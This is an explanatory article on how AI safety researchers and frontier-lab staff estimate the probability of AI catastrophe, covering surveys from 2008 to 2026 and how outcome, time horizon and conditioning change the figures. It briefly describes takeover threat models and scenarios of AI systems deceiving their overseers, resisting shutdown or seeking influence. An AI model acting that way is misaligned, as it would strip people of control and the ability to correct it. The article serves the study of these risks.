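# How likely do AI safety researchers and frontier lab staff think an AI catastrophe is? Surveys and stated estimates

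## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could end in catastrophe, and since about 2008 they have given many estimates of its probability in surveys, interviews and public arguments. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), after the mathematical notation for a probability. "Doom" covers several fears. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an explainer from September 2026, includes fears ranging from people using AI to design biological weapons to AI systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown. The estimates differ enormously. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put his below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his above 99%.

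There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a p(doom) expresses a degree of belief, often a loose one. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on language model alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend), has told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He has said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. According to Axios, a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The difference between 10% and 15% therefore means very little, though a difference as large as that between 5% and 50% is probably meaningful if both speakers had the same event in mind.

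### Where the habit came from

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports some early estimates, the best guesses of participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks about the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimates for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) were a 10% chance of it killing at least a million people, a 5% chance of it killing a billion, and a 5% chance of it killing everyone. The equal medians for a billion deaths and extinction suggest that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. For war, by contrast, the medians fell from 30% for a billion deaths to 4% for extinction.

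Tim Tyler, a programmer and sceptic, seems to have coined the term "p(doom)" in May 2009. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant doom of any kind. Two years later, Alexander Kruel began the *Interview series on risks from AI* for the same forum, emailing a fixed list of questions to academics and other AI researchers. One question asked for the probability of very bad consequences from badly made AI. Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, began his answer with "Depends a lot on how you define things," as reprinted in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. The term "p(doom)" spread to newspapers and podcasts in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

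### Who gives the figures

Most of the relevant figures come from three groups of people. Safety researchers try to reduce the risks from advanced AI, through either technical alignment research or work on strategy and governance. They work at universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and AI companies. Frontier lab staff work at the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies employ safety researchers, but also thousands of people in other roles, including engineers, product managers and executives. General machine learning (ML) researchers publish papers at the field's main conferences, on any subject, and serve as the comparison group.

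These groups overlap. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic called Alignment Science, is both a safety researcher and a frontier lab employee, and someone like him may well publish at the same conferences as general AI researchers. When a headline attributes a figure to "AI researchers", it is worth checking which group the figure comes from.

### Outcome, time horizon and conditions

Extinction is the narrowest outcome a p(doom) can describe. Permanent disempowerment is a wider outcome, in which humans survive but lose control over their future for good. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes, and people may or may not die as a result. The widest common term is existential catastrophe, which comes from the idea of existential risk. *Existential Risk*, an introductory website, defines that risk to include both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent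 life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A permanent worldwide dictatorship could meet that definition even if it killed nobody.

One person's estimate can more than triple depending on which outcome it covers. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, a safety researcher at a major lab put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2100 at 85%. The researcher thinks humans can lose their future without going extinct. They expect unchecked competition to turn our descendants into something alien to us, and AI to speed that process up. The only stable alternative they see is a totalitarian state that freezes its values in place.

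People who use the same word for different outcomes can also misjudge where they agree and where they disagree. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) illustrated this with an invented exchange. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob gives 5%, meaning extinction, and concludes that AI is worth the risk. Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice assumes his 5% refers to disempowerment, so they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether disempowerment is acceptable.

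The time horizon is the period that an estimate covers. King lists some of the periods that people assume without saying so, from the next five or ten years to the next two hundred, and adds that some speakers set no limit. An estimate with no limit has little bearing on AI policy. Legg, for example, told Kruel that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. The length of the period also matters, because a steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and about 53% over seventy-five.

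Safety researchers usually describe a risk that changes over time, though, so it is hard to convert an estimate for one time horizon into an estimate for another. Christiano placed almost all his probability of takeover within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Two people can share that view and agree completely about how dangerous the technology is, yet give very different probabilities of takeover by 2040. One who expects such AI in 2030 will give nearly the same figure for 2040 as for 2100, while one who expects it in 2070 will give a figure near zero for 2040.

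A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first. Kruel's question is a clear case, because he wrote the condition into a formula of the type P(A | B), where the upright bar means "given that". A was human extinction caused by AI, and B was that somebody builds an AI which can modify itself and which nobody can prove to be safe. A respondent who thought nobody would build such an AI this century could still answer 90%. To turn a conditional figure into an overall one, multiply it by the probability of the condition:

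P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence) + the risk from anything short of superintelligence

So someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe a 40% chance if superintelligence arrives, has an overall figure of 20% before adding the last term. They could quote either 40% or 20% in good faith.

An estimate may also be conditional on what people do about the danger. Christiano gave a 15% probability that AI systems built by humans would take over, allowing for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. He put the probability at about 50% if nobody made any effort, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, because companies have commercial reasons to build products that behave as intended.

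### Medians, means and ranges

Summarizing a survey in one number requires another choice, such as whether to report the median or the mean. Suppose seven people answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 50% and 90%. The median, the middle answer, is 10%. The mean, the sum divided by seven, is 25%, although five of the seven people gave a lower number. If the person who answered 90% had said 20% instead, the mean would fall to 15% and the median would stay at 10%.

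Surveys about AI catastrophe nearly always get many low answers and a smaller number of high ones, which pull the mean above the median. The February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in the field, had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent believes, but a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right has reason to adopt the mean as their own estimate. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median is a common mistake.

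The range from lowest to highest depends on only two people's answers, so readers can learn little from it about the rest. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, is more informative. In the invented set, the full range is 2% to 90%, but nobody gave an answer between 15% and 50%, and readers can see that gap only in the list of answers.

Blank answers affect all these summaries. Sandberg and Bostrom left them out and warned that some might have meant zero. If so, the true medians were lower than the published ones.

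Differences in wording do not explain every gap between surveys. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the forum post reporting Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, noted that the Oxford participants had estimated only the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. The 2021 questions were broader, but the commenter thought it unlikely that the Oxford participants saw enough extra risk outside those limits to explain the gap, and looked for other causes too, such as chance and who had chosen to answer.

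### One set of beliefs, three figures

In the discussion that followed the 2026 Summit survey, another forum user asked Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He instead gave his probability of AI takeover in that period, which was about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen after a takeover. Greenblatt's estimates are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

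Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs (AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power, about 50% of the people now living would die in expectation, and extinction would be about 25% likely. The 50% is an average across outcomes. It combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance of outcomes in which about 35% of people die on average, so the total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly 0.51.

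Putting the two men's numbers together gives this:

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI takeover within ten years | Shlegeris's own figure | about 35% |
| Expected share of living people who die because of it | 0.35 × 0.50 | about 18% |
| Chance that it happens and leads to human extinction | 0.35 × 0.25 | about 9% |

A newspaper could report any of the three figures as Shlegeris's p(doom). The highest is four times the lowest, even though all three reflect the same views. The multiplication is only approximate, since he "mostly" agreed with Greenblatt. Unlike the other figures, the 18% is an expected share of people. It means roughly that a person picked at random from those alive today has an 18% chance of dying this way, not that some particular disaster has an 18% chance of occurring.

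The 9% is also an answer to a different question from the one Shlegeris was asked. Greenblatt counts an extinction if AI takeover causes it within 300 years, so only the takeover has to happen within the ten years, and the last death may come centuries later. His definition of death is unusual because it includes changing a person's mind without consent so thoroughly that they become someone else.

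Greenblatt's extinction figure is as low as it is because he thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a slight wish to spare people might then be enough, and he thinks the AIs are perhaps 85% likely to have one. One reader replied that he could not put that likelihood above 10 to 15%. Combining his answer with a 35% chance of takeover would put extinction not far below 35%, so two people who agree on the chance of takeover can differ by a factor of three on extinction.

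### Survey answers, public statements and second-hand reports

Anonymous surveys are the best evidence of how opinion is spread across a group, because everyone receives the same question and no one has to protect an employer or a reputation. But readers cannot ask respondents what they meant, or see how the people who ignored the survey would have answered. Many respondents may also rely on one another's judgement, in which case fifty answers would reflect far fewer than fifty independent judgements. For example, the lab researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed thought the evidence for AI risk was weaker and more speculative than the kind that usually supports expensive policies, but believed in the risk anyway, partly because accomplished people do.

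A public estimate shows what a named person is willing to defend. Others can question it, the speaker can correct it, and anyone can check later whether it has changed. In September 2026, Hubinger put the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, specifying an outcome and a time horizon, which many speakers leave out. But people who volunteer a figure are not a representative sample of their colleagues, and their audience may influence what they say. King complains that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal membership among people worried about AI. A low one could serve the same purpose in other groups.

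Second-hand reports are the least reliable of the three because they tend to leave out qualifications. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with the evaluation organisation METR, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave more than 50% as his own impression and 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Axios lists only the 10 to 20% figure for him.

Fortune (2023) quoted Christiano from a podcast as putting the chance of doom at up to "50-50" shortly after human-level AI arrives, and the chance of a takeover in which most humans die at 10 to 20%. Lists of p(doom) figures have since repeated only the 50%. By the time the article appeared, Christiano had published a fuller set of estimates, partly because he had seen people misread the podcast numbers. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Takeover accounted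 for 22 percentage points of that, extinction by other routes such as war for 9, and failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments for the remaining 15. He put the chance that most humans die within those ten years at 20%.

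## The 2020 and 2021 surveys of safety researchers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit whose staff were more pessimistic about AI than almost anyone else in the field. Nine months earlier, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had surveyed a partly overlapping group, mainly to learn how they thought a catastrophe would happen. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they record what safety researchers believed when the field was small and few outsiders paid attention to it.

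### Bensinger's two questions

The first question was how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research (the research question). The second was how likely the same loss is because AI systems do not do or optimise for what the people deploying them wanted or intended (the misalignment question).

Both questions describe an existential catastrophe without using the term, because Bensinger worried that respondents would take it to mean extinction alone. He set no time limit and did not tell respondents to assume that anyone would build AGI (AI able to do most or nearly all human work). One respondent who answered about 2% to both questions also gave about a 94% chance that humans would achieve AGI, so doubt about achieving AGI did not explain the low answers.

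To answer the research question, respondents had to compare the real future with that of an otherwise similar world that made an enormous effort on technical safety, such as ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. Only the risk that such an effort would remove counts towards the answer. Someone who suspects that alignment is impossible, or that companies would ignore the solution, should therefore give a lower answer to this question than to the misalignment question. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% to the research question and 66% to the misalignment question gave those reasons. Of the 43 people who gave a single figure for each question, 29 gave a higher number for misalignment, nine gave the same number for both and five gave a lower number for misalignment. One of the five explained that some dangers from AI have technical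 solutions but are not alignment problems.

Bensinger did not define "drastically" in the survey. In the discussion that followed, he said he would count losing a tenth of the future's value as drastic. Other readers thought the word implied losing most of it, which is how the philosopher Toby Ord uses the idea. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he thought a typical AGI catastrophe would destroy at least 98% of the future's value, but he said he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again. At least one respondent struggled with the wording and answered 20% as a compromise between a higher figure for a good future that fell far short of its potential and a lower one for outright disaster.

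### How the answers differed

The mean answers were about 30% on the research question and 40% on the misalignment question, with medians of 20% and 30%. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%. The middle half ranged from 10% to about 50% on the research question and from 15% to just over 60% on the misalignment question. On the misalignment question, 18 people answered 50% or more and nine answered 10% or less. The averages exclude one further respondent, who gave only ranges, 10 to 50% and 10 to 90%.

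Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the questions on to people at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Respondents could choose whether to name their employer; 17 did not, and nobody named DeepMind.

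| Employer named | Respondents | Mean, research question | Mean, misalignment question | Lowest and highest, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 10% to 56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2% to 30% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66% to 98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 6% to 50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15% to 63% |
| None | 17 (one gave only ranges) | 33% | 45% | 3% to 95% |

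These groups are tiny. The CHAI row averages two people's answers on misalignment, 15% and 63%, so it shouldn't be read as the institution's view. The MIRI result is harder to dismiss, because all five of its respondents gave higher answers on misalignment than anyone who named another employer. OpenAI's six respondents had the lowest average on both questions. They were also the only people in the survey who said they worked at a frontier lab, and all but one were technical safety researchers, so their answers don't show what OpenAI's other employees thought.

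Technical researchers gave higher figures than people working on strategy or governance. The 26 respondents who described their work as technical safety research alone had medians of about 23% on the research question and 35% on misalignment, while the ten who ticked only strategy or governance had medians of 12% and about 17%. MIRI accounts for part of the difference, since four of its five respondents were in the technical group. Without those four, the technical medians fall to 20% and 30%, still above the strategists' figures. But the strategists disagreed widely on misalignment, with six putting it at 18% or less, three at 50% and one at 95%.

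The survey grew out of an argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, in which Bensinger had quoted a prediction he made in 2017. He had expected at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind to give a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did so, and he reported that his prediction was wrong. Five of the other eight answered exactly 10%, so a prediction of "10% or more" would have been correct, with 16 out of 19.

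### What readers had expected

Before releasing the results, Bensinger published the questions in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* and invited readers to guess the answers. Michael Aird, who kept a public database of existential risk estimates, expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the research question. The survey's actual mean was 30% and its median was 20%. Aird's own answer was about 4%.

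Aird had explained his reasoning, so we can see where he went wrong. He expected MIRI staff to make up about a quarter of the respondents and average 40%, and everyone else to average 7%. MIRI's share of the replies was somewhat smaller than he had guessed. The MIRI respondents averaged 70%, and the people who named other employers averaged about 19%. His guesses were therefore too low for both groups, by a larger factor outside MIRI.

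Others also guessed too low. One reader guessed a mean for each organisation and was too low on both questions for all five that appear in the results. The largest error was for Open Philanthropy, where the reader expected 8% on misalignment and the four respondents averaged 35%. Clarke, who had already run a survey of his own, guessed medians of 5% for both questions. Another forecaster guessed too high, expecting a mean of 69% on the research question, but people who knew the field well mostly underestimated how worried their colleagues were.

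After the results came out, Aird compared them with the estimates in his database, and they ranked about fourth highest out of roughly 15. The estimates from Ord, the AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers and the 2008 Oxford conference survey were all lower. The few higher ones included those of Buck Shlegeris and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work. This puzzled Aird. Most of the earlier estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger had contacted, so he expected the average of 44 such people to fall near the middle of the list.

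The list is only a rough basis for comparison, however. Aird warns in the database's notes that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures, and that most estimates in a category do not measure exactly the same thing. For example, Ord's figure covered the next hundred years, while Bensinger's questions had no time limit.

The Oxford survey had asked a narrower question too. Its participants' median estimates for extinction were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% from engineered pandemics and 19% from all causes together. Aird doubted that the narrower wording explained the gap, since three quarters of a 20% risk would have to come from outcomes the wording excluded. Another participant in the discussion gave the Oxford survey little weight because it was thirteen years old. Sandberg and Bostrom had called it informal and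 warned of biases, including unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely after it is broken down into separate possibilities.

Bensinger suspected instead that the gap arose because people with high estimates were less willing to publish them. Someone who calls a danger likely sounds like a crank, whereas calling it unlikely but worth attention sounds like careful science. One reader had noticed that they gave lower probabilities for powerful AI within ten years when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. Aird replied that the theory also predicts high figures in anonymous surveys, and that earlier surveys, including Clarke's, had produced lower figures than Bensinger's. I think Aird's reply shows that reluctance to publish doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may have had some effect on the named estimates.

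### Bensinger's influence and the respondents' doubts

Bensinger said he might have affected the results himself. Many recipients knew that he worked at MIRI and put a high probability on AI catastrophe, and some had followed the forum argument. They may have shifted their answers towards his or wanted to please him. He also checked whether his MIRI colleagues were unusually likely to reply and found little sign that they were. They made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

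Removing the five MIRI respondents from the published answers lowers the means to about 25% and 35% and the median on the research question from 20% to 15%, but the median on misalignment stays at 30%. That 30% therefore does not depend on MIRI's staff, unless several more of them are among the 17 people who named no employer. The data cannot show whether Bensinger's name attracted worried people at other organisations or put off calmer ones.

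Respondents attached many caveats to their numbers. A technical researcher at CHAI or Berkeley, who answered 68% and 63%, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily shift the figures by tens of percentage points. Another respondent had spent about three minutes on the survey. The person who gave only ranges said their probabilities were too unstable for anything more precise, and preferred to describe AI risk as a problem some group should treat as its top priority.

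Some answers depended heavily on how people read the question. An FHI strategist gave 50% on misalignment but said that the answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading. Taken literally, the question covers cases where AI systems fail to do what people want only because they are too weak, including futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. A MIRI respondent who gave 96% would have said 85% if the question had excluded cases where developers deploy an AI without caring what it does. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader wondered whether the highest answers came from people who had assumed that misalignment would happen and estimated only the damage. The reply was that at least one person in the field sincerely held a view that extreme.

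Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the survey for his newsletter, told readers not to cite it as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. That seems right, because the survey is poor evidence for any particular average. It is still good evidence that many safety researchers in 2021 thought the danger was large and that they disagreed greatly about its size.

### A similar group with a lower median

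Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. They published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021, a week after Bensinger's results. The survey was mainly about how a catastrophe might happen, but respondents also estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. The median rose to 25% when respondents considered a world in which people associated with effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety and governance.

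Clarke and his colleagues defined catastrophe more broadly than Bensinger, including war and deliberate misuse as well as AI systems that go against their developers' intentions. The 10% is therefore surprisingly low compared with Bensinger's 30% for misalignment.

Part of the difference probably comes from who answered. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of the 27 who did so in 2021. The 2020 survey also went to more governance groups and small organisations, but not to OpenAI or DeepMind. But the 2021 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had a median estimate of 26% on misalignment, so MIRI staff cannot account for the whole gap.

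The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 respondents chose from a list that ran from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which Bensinger thought would make low answers look normal. Clarke used a list because people reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves. Nobody gave both formats to the same people, so the size of the effect is unknown. The two surveys do show that the median for "AI safety researchers" could differ by a factor of three within a year, depending on who ran the survey, who answered it and how they were asked.

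### Five ways to a catastrophe

For the main part of the 2020 survey, respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened. They then estimated how likely it was that each of these scenarios had caused it:

- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world and leaves a future with very little of what people value. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.
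- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future. This comes from Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. This is the other half of Christiano's essay.
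- Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe with nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.

A sixth option covered everything else. The scenario about measurable goals is the least intuitive. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates it with a robot policeman told to reduce the crime rate. The robot could succeed by making crimes hard to report, and could then deceive anyone who tried to close the loophole.

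Respondents as a group did not rate any of the five scenarios much more likely than the others. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were 15 to 18% and 25% respectively. Alexander had expected war and misuse to be rated most likely, since they need less speculation about future technology and could happen sooner. He reported a slight tendency for people to worry most about their own specialism, with policy people more concerned about war and misuse and technical people more concerned about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He put the difference at roughly 10% against 15%.

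However, few individual respondents thought the scenarios equally likely. Most (89%) gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives a benchmark for this disagreement. If respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance between an answer and the mean would have been about 28 percentage points for every option. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, and 13 for "Superintelligence", so the field was perhaps half as divided as in that hypothetical case. It did not divide into distinct schools of thought either. When Bensinger asked whether people who favoured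 one scenario tended to favour another, the survey team reported in the comments on the survey write-up that it had found only weak correlations.

Respondents had little confidence in their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). Most (69%) reported that they now thought the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. They may have come to expect that something else would go wrong first, rather than to find the scenario itself implausible.

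### Objections to the categories

The definition of an AI catastrophe covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this oddly includes some catastrophes that happen for lack of AI. If nobody had built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroyed civilisation, the war would count as a catastrophe due to AI, provided a well-aligned AGI would have prevented it. Another reader objected that the definition mixed the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, which call for opposite remedies.

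The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases, because better decisions about AI would have prevented the disaster either way, but admitted they should have said so. They guessed that most participants had never thought of the problem, though at least one remembered being unsure whether to count these catastrophes.

The scenarios also overlapped. An arms race could lead to a war and to the hasty release of a misaligned system, and respondents would have had to decide which one had caused the catastrophe. In about ten trial runs before the survey, one tester would ask the team to change how the scenarios excluded one another, and the next would ask them to change it back. Clarke later concluded that some respondents had probably understood the questions differently without anyone noticing, because the field did not yet have categories that most of its members would accept.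 Some of the measured disagreement about what will happen may therefore come from different interpretations of the labels.

### The same total for different reasons

The near-even result could arise even if individual researchers disagree sharply about which scenarios are most likely. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The first thinks there is an 8% chance of one caused by a hostile AI and a 2% chance of one caused by a war, and the second has these figures the other way round. Their average is 5% for each cause, though neither thinks the two are equally likely. If a treaty halved the risk from war, the first researcher's total would fall to 9% and the second's to 6%, so people with the same p(doom) can disagree about how much a policy would reduce the danger.

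Summaries of the 2020 survey had the same problem. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* presents the 10% median as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction. But the figure also covered war, misuse and catastrophes that people survive, and the median respondent gave only 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The respondents' probability of extinction from unaligned AI must have been lower than 10%, though the published results do not show by how much.

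One reader tried to derive priorities from the even split, calculating that work on international cooperation might matter about half as much as work on the hardest alignment problems. The survey team doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and a rushed, misaligned AI less likely. The reader replied that uncertainty is itself a reason to spread effort across several problems. This supports diversification in general, but not the particular ratio.

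Later work moved away from asking for probabilities of fixed scenarios. In *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, Clarke (2022) proposed a new set of categories, calling it a quick and not fully satisfying attempt. Clarke had also come to think that interviews might have worked better than a questionnaire, because an interviewer can find out what a respondent means and fix a bad question partway through. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, partly to capture ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey.

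## The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25%. The organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, but some readers disputed this. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report on the results. The organisers checked the report's claims by hand and found no errors.

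### Who answered

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism movement, runs the Summit. According to a 2026 CEA job advertisement, *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team*, the team that organises it holds "high-trust, intimate" meetings for people working on AI safety and governance.

The Summit is not open to applicants. Labenz and Thomson (2023), in *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, explained how the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) chose about 160 guests for that year's event. A committee of eight advisers picked some of them for their work and for how much they could help other guests. The organisers also asked about 25 people to recommend less well-known contacts. The event was for grantmakers as well as researchers, and Labenz and Thomson said they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. *CEA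 is hiring for a Chief of Staff Events Team*, from August 2025, describes a more senior gathering, presenting the Summit as the leading event for coordinating "senior stakeholders" in AI safety. The organisers' report on the 2026 survey does not explain how they chose that year's guests.

The results cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers acknowledge in a footnote that this adds a second sampling bias to the one from surveying the Summit's guests. They did not report how many people they asked or how many answered, so the response rate is unknown. If attendance was still near 160, the 59 would be a little over a third of it. It is also unclear whether the people who withheld their answers were more or less worried than the rest.

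### The risk estimates

The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The mean was 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Answers in the twenties were the most common, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Nine people answered 70% or more, and without them the mean would be at most 28%.

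The question does not mention AI. A respondent who feared an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war should have included that risk in their estimate, so the median for AI alone is at most 25%. The difference is probably small for most respondents, since they were attending an event largely about AI. But one respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

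### What respondents meant by disempowerment

The published question did not define disempowerment, and the written comments show that respondents used their own definitions. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Their total therefore included some outcomes they did not necessarily consider catastrophes.

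Others excluded those outcomes. One counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. This respondent would not call it disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to a successor species, even AIs, that kept many of their values. Another would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

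The choice of reading can greatly change an answer. For example, someone might see a 5% chance of extinction, a 15% chance that AI systems seize control and ignore human values, and a 20% chance that people willingly hand control to AI successors that share those values. They would answer 20% on the narrower reading and 40% on the broader one.

Some respondents doubted that the two halves of the question could be separated. One believed humanity could avoid disempowerment, but thought that if progress is fundamentally disempowering, extinction is also quite likely, because giving up control would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used. Another did not see how humans could keep control of something far more capable than themselves, and expected competition between companies and countries to lead someone to build it. The respondent who mentioned nuclear war asked how much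 control most people have even today over how they spend their time.

A permanent dictatorship is harder to classify. If a small group used AI to take over the world, nearly everyone would lose power for good, but some humans would keep it. Nobody says in the published comments on the question whether this counts. The omission matters because many of the same respondents were worried about this outcome, as their answers about priorities show.

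### AGI dates and their link to risk

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counted as fully automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if employers had not adopted the machines.

| | Year with a 25% chance of AGI | Year with a 50% chance of AGI |
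|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 48 | 59 |
| Median | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Earliest and latest | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

The definition includes physical work, which led some respondents to give later dates. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because they expected robots to be the limiting factor. Another pointed out that construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers need human-like bodies, and thought such jobs made up more than 10% of roles in the economy.

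The narrow spread of dates doesn't show that respondents were confident, since fifty people could all answer 2033 while each thinking that AGI might take another century. In the discussion of the results, a reader argued that the survey understated how uncertain AGI dates are. He cited two forecasters from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2195, with 10% on either side, and Eli Lifland's equivalent range was 2028 to 2165. Buck Shlegeris, who gave his 35% estimate of AI takeover in the same discussion, replied that those ranges describe one person's uncertainty, while the survey's range describes how far people's middle estimates differ.

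People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the AGI date and the risk estimate was −0.25, which means that a straight-line relationship with the AGI date accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

With only 59 people, even the direction of the correlation is uncertain. If they were a random sample from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's correlation would run from about −0.48 to just above zero. It is doubtful that they resemble a random sample of any group.

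If the relationship is real, one possible explanation is that early AGI leaves less time to solve the technical problems or pass laws, so a person who comes to expect an earlier date might reasonably raise their risk estimate. Someone who expects AI to improve very quickly might also have separate reasons to expect both early AGI and a loss of control. Or people may pick up both opinions from the same colleagues. The deadline of 2100 probably explains little, since even the latest answer, 2045, leaves 55 years for a catastrophe to happen. A single survey cannot separate these explanations or show that persuading someone of a later date would make them less worried.

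### Priorities for further work

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources.

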